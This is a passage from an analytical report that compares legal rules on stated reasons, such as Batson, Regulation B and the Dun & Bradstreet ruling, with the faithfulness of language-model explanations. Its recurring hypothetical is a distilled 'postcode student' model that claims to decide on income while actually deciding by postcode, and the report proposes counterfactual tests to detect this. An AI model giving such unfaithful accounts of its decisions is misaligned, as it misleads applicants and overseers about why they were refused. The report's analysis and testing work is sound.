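The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) concludes that the limits of the harmless-error rule are still unclear. Hickman and colleagues' summer 2026 update lists no later Supreme Court case on this kind of review. The *Chenery* rule may be narrowing elsewhere, though. Since 2024, courts have decided for themselves what statutes mean instead of deferring to agencies. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reports that a federal appeals judge suggested *Chenery*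 may therefore not apply to purely legal questions. That would fit the rule's original purpose, since agencies have no special judgement to protect on questions that courts decide.

### Genuine reasons

To find out whether a stated reason was the real one, a court would have to investigate what officials were thinking, and courts usually refuse. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. The Court reasoned that judges may not be questioned in that way and that administrators deserve the same respect. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows courts to inquire into the thinking of officials who have made formal findings, but only if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

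The e-cigarette companies failed to meet that standard. They suspected that the FDA had used secret criteria set out in internal memos. The FDA said that the memos played no role, and the Court declined to examine whether that was true.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which a challenge of this kind succeeded. The Secretary of Commerce said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department had asked only after Commerce approached it. The Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived.

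The reason therefore failed because it wasn't genuine, even though it was good enough as a justification. But the Court also said judges can't reject a stated reason merely because an official had other, unstated reasons. This resembles the distinction between a false explanation and an incomplete one. An official who really wanted the data for voting rights could have kept silent about also hoping for some political advantage.

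In 2026 the Court heard a similar accusation but didn't resolve it. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for alleged misconduct. She called the allegation "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her decisions on interest rates, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now*. The Court ruled 5–4 in her favour because she hadn't received enough notice or a chance to be heard, as Mayer Brown explains in *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that this interim ruling didn't decide whether the president could lawfully remove her for cause. The ruling protects a person's chance to answer a stated reason, which matters even before anyone knows whether the reason is genuine.

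Courts investigate sincerity much more readily in jury selection. American lawyers can strike a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to do so because of race. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the Supreme Court restated the procedure:

1. The defendant presents initial evidence that a strike was racial.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
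3. The defence can argue that this wasn't the actual reason, and the trial judge decides whether it was.

Terry Pitchford, who is black, faced the death penalty in Mississippi. The prosecutor struck four of the five black potential jurors, giving as reasons that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The trial judge found each reason race-neutral and went no further. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this wasn't enough because nobody had decided whether these were the real reasons. In this report's terms, the trial judge checked that the explanations were acceptable on their face but didn't check whether they were faithful.

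Courts usually test a stated reason by looking for white jurors who also fitted it but whom the prosecutor kept. The Court noted that this is often the only way to prove such a case. Pitchford's lawyers later argued that white jurors with the same family and marital circumstances had stayed on the panel. This comparison is a naturally occurring version of a counterfactual input, with race changed and the stated reason held constant. It is rough because two jurors always differ in other ways, and the prosecutor can point to one of them.

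An experimenter can test a model's stated reason much better than a court can test an official's, by submitting the same application a hundred times with only the postcode changed. The courts' main reasons for not probing officials' minds are that it would mean cross-examining people such as cabinet secretaries and intruding on another branch of government, and rerunning a bank's loan model does neither.

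### Accurate reasons in lending

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is the American rule that comes closest to requiring faithful explanations. A lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant its specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

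The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the commentary, a lender can't leave out any principal reason, and must disclose a factor even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the commentary's example of a car's age. A lender may therefore give an accurate reason that puzzles the applicant, but not an inaccurate one that seems sensible.

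Suppose the postcode student refuses a high earner in postcode B and writes "I decide on income". If the bank copies that into its notice, the notice is inaccurate, even though the teacher did decide on income. The bank has to name the postcode. Whether it may use postcodes at all is a separate question under discrimination law, and the disclosure would help the applicant raise it.

The commentary also helps with the dispute over incomplete explanations. A lender doesn't have to list everything that influenced the score, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But if income and postcode were both principal reasons, the notice must include both. This is close to the completeness Barez and colleagues require of a faithful explanation.

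For lenders that use points, the commentary suggests ways to select the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. Another is to compare her with the average for all applicants. Some invented scores show that the two can rank the reasons differently:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
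|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| Postcode | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Years in job | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost most on her postcode (25 points), followed by her income (20). Compared with all applicants, she lost most on income (35), followed by postcode (20). Both rankings are accurate because they compare her with different groups. A notice that lists both factors avoids most of the problem.

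A language model has no points to look up, so the bank has to measure each factor's influence another way. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B against many lenders, said that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is complex. The bureau warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders need to be able to check their accuracy. In 2023 the bureau added in another circular that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason.

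Circulars like these are less durable than the regulation. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. But the duty to describe the factors actually considered comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it applies whether or not any circular remains in force.

An applicant can learn little from even an accurate notice. The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the lender can simply write "length of residence". An applicant who reads "postcode" learns which feature mattered, but not which postcodes the bank prefers. The notice could therefore be faithful and still do poorly on a simulatability test.

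### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much a change in the personal data would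 have changed the result.

That suggestion is close to the counterfactual tests that researchers use, and a bank can follow it without understanding how its model works internally. For the postcode student, the bank would have to report that a higher income would not have changed the decision but a different postcode would have. The approach is less reliable when several changes would each have reversed the decision. A bank whose model uses both features could truthfully tell the applicant that a higher income would have reversed the decision without mentioning the postcode, and she would have no reason to suspect that the postcode mattered.

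Companies can't refuse an explanation simply by calling their method a trade secret. If they believe an explanation would reveal one, they have to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs their interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

This right covers wholly automated decisions. The Court read that condition broadly in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a person makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

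Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so when people can use Article 86 in practice depends on any amendments. The article is also less explicit than the Court's ruling. It doesn't explicitly require the "main elements" to be the factors that influenced the model's output, although an explanation that named the wrong factors would hardly be meaningful.

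### Do legal reasons have to be sincere?

Judges might not meet the standard that Regulation B sets for lenders. According to Schauer, the Legal Realists, a group of American scholars, believed that a judge often sees the preferred outcome in a flash and then looks for legal support. On this view, a judicial opinion justifies the result after the fact with rules and precedents, rather than reporting how the judge reached it. Schauer thinks that many opinions, perhaps most, aren't fully candid about how the judge decided, and so people exaggerate the importance of candour.

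Schauer also mentions that judges speak of judgments that "will not write", which he treats as evidence that judges usually decide before they work out their reasons. But the phrase also suggests that having to write reasons can constrain the outcome, if a judge who can't find an adequate argument changes the decision. The written reasons would then have some influence even though they didn't prompt the original choice.

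In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman defends a duty of sincerity for judges. He argues that courts use force against people, who are entitled to reasons they can examine, and that this exchange breaks down if judges don't believe what they write. A judge must believe that the stated reasons are enough to justify the decision, but can leave out other considerations. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Mathilde Cohen questions whether a duty to give reasons requires those reasons to be sincere. If a reason is valid and public, people can criticise it, rely on it and hold the court to it in later cases, whatever the judge privately thought.

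Cohen's position is persuasive for purposes that depend only on the text, such as guiding future behaviour, but less so where the stated reason conceals something the decision-maker wasn't allowed to consider. A prosecutor who strikes a juror because of race could cite the juror's lateness, which would be a valid reason, and the *Batson* procedure exists because giving a valid reason isn't enough.

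Sincerity is also different from faithfulness. A judge who decides on a hunch, then finds an argument and comes to believe it, is sincere in Schwartzman's sense, but the argument didn't produce the decision. A judge can also be honestly mistaken about why she decided as she did. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything it writes, so a duty of sincerity would be hard to apply to one. A duty of faithfulness avoids this problem because a bank can test how its model's decisions change when the inputs change, without knowing what the model believes.

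### Which duties require faithfulness?

The hardest case for the law is one in which the stated reason is false but would have justified the decision. Suppose the postcode student refuses a low earner in postcode B and cites her income. The bank could properly have refused her because of her income, but the student would have approved her if she had lived in postcode A. The table shows the result of applying each standard to this refusal, as if the bank were subject to all of them.

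| Standard | What the decision-maker has to show | Is "low income" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* and *State Farm* | The reason given at the time supports the decision | Probably |
| *Commerce v. New York* | The reason wasn't contrived, if a challenger has strong evidence that it was | Not once such evidence exists |
| *Batson* | The stated reason was the actual one | No, if comparable applicants in postcode A were approved |
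| Regulation B | The notice names the principal factors actually considered | No |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The explanation describes the procedure actually applied | No |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The explanation covers the main elements of the decision | Probably not |

The first standard mainly requires a justification, though it must be the decision-maker's own and they must give it on time. The others require some degree of faithfulness, but they differ in who has to uncover the problem. In a pretext case the challenger has to find the evidence, while Regulation B makes the lender responsible for accuracy from the start. This matters because the low earner knows her income is low and has little reason to doubt the notice. Unless the bank or a regulator reruns her application with a different postcode, she will probably never learn that the stated reason was false.

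## Can a decision-maker adopt reasons that someone else wrote?

Legal rules about stated reasons mostly assume that the decision-maker wrote the reasons, but judges sometimes copy them from someone else. A judge may ask the winning lawyer to draft the findings, or paste one side's written argument into the judgment. When the losing side appeals, a higher court has to decide whether the copied reasons count as the judge's own. These cases are the closest legal parallel to a model trained to imitate another model's explanations.

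### Judges who copied one side's draft

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). In 1975 Bessemer City, a small city in North Carolina, was hiring someone to run its recreation programmes. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among the eight applicants. The four men on the selection committee voted for a 24-year-old man who had just graduated in physical education, and the committee's only woman voted for Anderson.

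Anderson sued a city for sex discrimination. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won, gave the main reasons, and asked her lawyer to draft more detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge then issued the final findings. The lawyer's draft was an answer-conditioned rationale, because the lawyer already knew who had won.

An appeals court gave the findings extra scrutiny because of how the judge had prepared them, and ruled against Anderson. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It had criticised the practice before, and it warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the judge's, so an appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. It saw no reason to doubt that these were the judge's own conclusions, because the memorandum had set the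 framework, the city had been able to respond, and the final findings differed considerably from the draft.

The copying was far more extensive in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth after his mother's uterus ruptured. The trial judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent and awarded about $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the family's closing submissions, without attribution. The judge wrote 40 himself, and the other seven were a mixture.

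A majority of the provincial appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the copying didn't justify one. The Supreme Court presumed that the judge had acted with integrity and impartiality. To rebut this, the defendants had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that he hadn't considered the issues and decided them independently. They failed because the judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages.

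The Court then found serious errors in the same reasons and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. For example, the judge had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, although nobody could have delivered the baby in time to prevent the damage. A judge can therefore decide independently and still give bad reasons, so the reasons need to be checked even when the judge is found to have been independent.

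### Signs of an independent decision

LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects cases in which courts looked for evidence that a judge had thought about borrowed text. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), the judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its typing errors and its references to numbered facts that the judgment didn't contain. The brief's author counted 94 changes, which convinced the appeals court that the judge had at least read it, but the court still ruled that the judge's findings were inadequate.

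In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), Maine's highest court sent a case back because the judge had asked the winning lawyer for findings without indicating why that side had won. There was a lot of conflicting evidence, so the lawyer couldn't have known which parts had persuaded the judge. Anderson's lawyer, by contrast, had the judge's memorandum to work from.

American courts are stricter about judges copying opinions, which explain why they reached a result, than about judges copying findings of fact. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a judge had simply accepted the reasons in one side's briefs. The appeals court objected that this conceals which arguments persuaded the judge and why the others failed to. In an Alberta case described by ABlawg (2012), the judgments consisted of excerpts from both sides' arguments, and the appeals court still ordered a new hearing.

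In these cases, the best evidence that the judge reasoned independently is a record of the judge's reasoning from before the draft, or changes the judge made to the draft. Ordinary distillation provides neither. The student doesn't write out its own reasoning before it learns the teacher's text, and the training loss penalises it for departing from that text. Any departures that remain may only mean that the student failed to learn the wording.

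### Why the presumption doesn't fit a model

The Canadian presumption is based on the fact that judges hear the evidence, can reject a draft they disagree with, and have sworn to decide impartially. A student model has taken no such oath, and training adjusts it until it produces the teacher's sentences, whether or not it decides the way they describe. The postcode student writes "I decide on income" in every case, even when its decision contradicts the sentence.

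Challenging the presumption would also be harder for a loan applicant than it was for the hospital. The hospital's lawyers could compare the judgment with the family's submissions and count the copied paragraphs. An applicant usually has only one letter, and even if she found the teacher's version of the sentence, it wouldn't show her how the student decided.

A bank could earn some trust by showing that its model's decisions follow the stated reasons across thousands of paired applications. This evidence would apply only to that model, so the bank would need to repeat the test after further training. Applicants can't run such a test, but the bank can do so cheaply, which is a good argument for making the bank prove that its stated reasons are accurate. This would go further than Regulation B, which requires lenders to state accurate reasons but not to prove their accuracy.

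### Four purposes of legal reasons

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that machine explanations fail to serve three of the four purposes of legal reasons and serve the fourth dangerously well. They mostly discuss methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction already made, but they also consider language models.

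Having to give reasons can help a person make better decisions by making them decide more carefully, but a prediction algorithm doesn't use an explanation that another program produces afterwards. This objection is weaker for a model that writes its reasons first. It also underestimates how explanations can affect the people who run the system. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence designers and deployers, but expect the effect to be small. Yet a bank that had to print "postcode" on thousands of refusal letters would have a strong incentive to stop using postcodes. If its model had learned to imitate the explanations of a teacher model that decides by income, the letters would cite income instead, and the bank would no longer have that incentive.

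Reasons support due process because people need them to contest a decision. According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, methods like SHAP provide clues that an expert has to investigate, and most people can't read the charts these methods produce. Lenders and applicants also have opposing interests, and a lender can manipulate the explanation. A language model makes the explanation readable, but its fluent prose can hide that the explanation is unreliable.

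Giving reasons supports human agency by treating the person affected as an autonomous adult and letting the decision-maker act as one too. The decision-maker's benefit disappears when a machine decides. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave open whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity. One reply is that the bank owes the applicant this respect, and its staff can show it by answering her questions and correcting mistakes.

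Machine explanations are effective, perhaps too effective, at getting people to accept a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a report that GPT-4 wrote coherent explanations even for wrong answers. This is their most convincing objection to borrowed explanations, because imitation rewards a student model for sounding like a good decision-maker.

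They conclude that a right to an explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good, and admit they have no alternative. Abolishing the right would give a refused applicant even less basis for contesting the decision, so this evidence better supports requiring companies to test explanations before relying on them.

### Can a person delegate the thinking?

A person may also adopt reasons that a model wrote. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The system would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend a result with its own analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to read a transcript.

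A decision that a referee signs carelessly could be hard to undo. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so it might be unable to correct a factual mistake that the referee missed. *Anderson* similarly requires an appeals court to accept a trial judge's account of the evidence if it is plausible, even if the appeals court would have weighed the evidence differently. This deference makes sense only if somebody has weighed the evidence.

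Pasquale argues that in many cases officials have a duty to do the thinking themselves. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had to consider the representations people made about the site, but relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations. Staff could help him learn what they contained, but he couldn't rely on other people's assessment of their worth.

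Officials have always had help from clerks, so one could treat the model as another clerk. Pasquale replies that a clerk understands the world the case is about, whereas a model only predicts the next token and has no experience of hardship. But predicting tokens describes a model's output and reveals little about the computation behind it, which can include working through the evidence. Pasquale also argues that an official has to consider the case whoever wrote the draft. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what models can do.

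He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human. He also concedes that it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official really considered the arguments. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts they would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and audits cost money.

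The Nevada department could audit its referees fairly easily by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error and counting how often they catch it before the ruling goes out. Xu and colleagues used edited papers to test models in a similar way. If a model repeats its answer after the decisive fact in a document has changed, it hasn't considered that document in any useful sense.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

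Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think searching for a model's actual reasons is mostly a mistake. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. That motive explains what he does but doesn't justify it, since he could see a doctor without putting anyone at risk.

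Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP don't provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide. Each method approximates a complex model with a simple one around a single case, and the approximation for one applicant may not hold for the next. Babic and colleagues propose that people affected by important decisions should receive a justification instead. For example, a patient placed low on a kidney waiting list would learn how factors such as need and the chance of a successful transplant support that position. They say that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. But they don't think a machine should write the justification, because choosing between moral principles is a job for people.

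Their main analogy is with appeals. An appeals court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't ask what else may have influenced the judge, who may not know their own real motives. This is probably the best reply to critics of machine-written reasons. People also often write their reasons after deciding, as in *Anderson*, where the judge announced the winner before the detailed findings existed. It would be inconsistent to reject a model's reason only because the model wrote it after deciding.

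But the reply excuses reasons for coming late, not for being false. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that a bribe would matter on appeal, so motives can matter there. Courts also check whether a prosecutor's stated reason for striking a juror was the real one. In *Cojocaru*, the judges looked beyond the written reasons too, but only to ask whether the trial judge had thought about the issues, not which consideration had decided the case. A bank, unlike an appeals court, can rerun the decision with one fact changed.

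Another of their examples shows why the actual reason matters. They imagine a fully transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to argue that understanding a system doesn't make it trustworthy. But a patient could object to the rule only after someone discovered it. If she were also older and less likely to survive surgery, the hospital could justify her low place on those grounds, and she would never learn that her car had counted against her.

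Babic and colleagues could answer that a justification may also cover the process behind a decision. That would expose the car, but it requires some of the knowledge about the model that they want to do without. A refused applicant has an interest in both a justification, which shows whether the bank had good grounds to refuse her, and a faithful explanation, which shows whether it acted on them.

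### What a legal expert made of a model's reasons

An experiment on human rights cases shows that a model's actual grounds can be far from acceptable legal ones. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model, LEGAL-BERT, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 out of 1. The model doesn't write reasons, so the researchers used two methods to extract the passages that most influenced its predictions.

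Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A sufficiency of 1 means that the passages alone preserve the model's confidence, and a comprehensiveness of 1 means that removing them lowers that confidence as much as blanking out the whole text. A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. The expert judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

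| Method of choosing passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC's passages accounted for the model's predictions much better than random ones did, but the expert rejected most of them. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of lawyers. Some of the rejections may be due to the extraction methods, which often cut sentences into fragments such as "stated that, based". A fragment can be useless to a reader even if it comes from a passage that contains a proper legal ground. The study also used ten cases and had one expert make the final judgements, so it can't show how common the problem is.

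For comparison, another expert chose 91 passages from the same cases, against 168 for MaRC. The expert's passages were longer and kept the sequence of events that a lawyer needs. Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were poor substitutes for the expert as judges. Their best agreement with the expert was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the margin of error included zero.

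A student trained on generated legal rationales would probably write complete sentences about recognised legal grounds. An expert might well accept those grounds, but they might have little to do with the student's prediction. The law questions in Hase and Potts's experiment are closer to this case, because the model wrote its own reasons. Training didn't make those reasons a better guide to how the model would decide related cases. But Hase and Potts didn't train it on a teacher's legal rationales, so the result is only indirect evidence about borrowed ones.

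### A test for each legal demand

The law sets five main requirements for a stated reason, though few decisions have to meet all of them. The table pairs each requirement with a test that a bank could run on its model. In the example, the postcode student has refused a low earner in postcode B after writing "I decide on income".

| Legal demand | Test | Result for the postcode student |
|---|---|---|
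| **Contemporaneous:** the decision-maker gives the reason with the decision | Check the log for the time of each. To learn whether the reason also influenced the answer, replace it with filler and have the model answer again | Passes on timing, though the answer would probably be the same without the reason |
| **Genuine:** the stated reason was the actual one | Raise the income and keep the postcode fixed | Fails, because it still refuses |
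| **Accurate:** the reason includes every principal factor | Change each of the other factors in turn, and compare those that alter the decision with those the reason names | Fails, because moving the applicant to postcode A brings approval |
| **General:** the reason also holds for similar cases | Have an observer use the reason to predict decisions on new applications, and compare with predictions made without it | Fails wherever income and postcode point to different decisions |
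| **Open to challenge:** the person affected can dispute the reason and get a fresh decision | Enter a high earner's income as low, let the model refuse, then correct the error and resubmit | Fails in postcode B, because the refusal stands after the correction |
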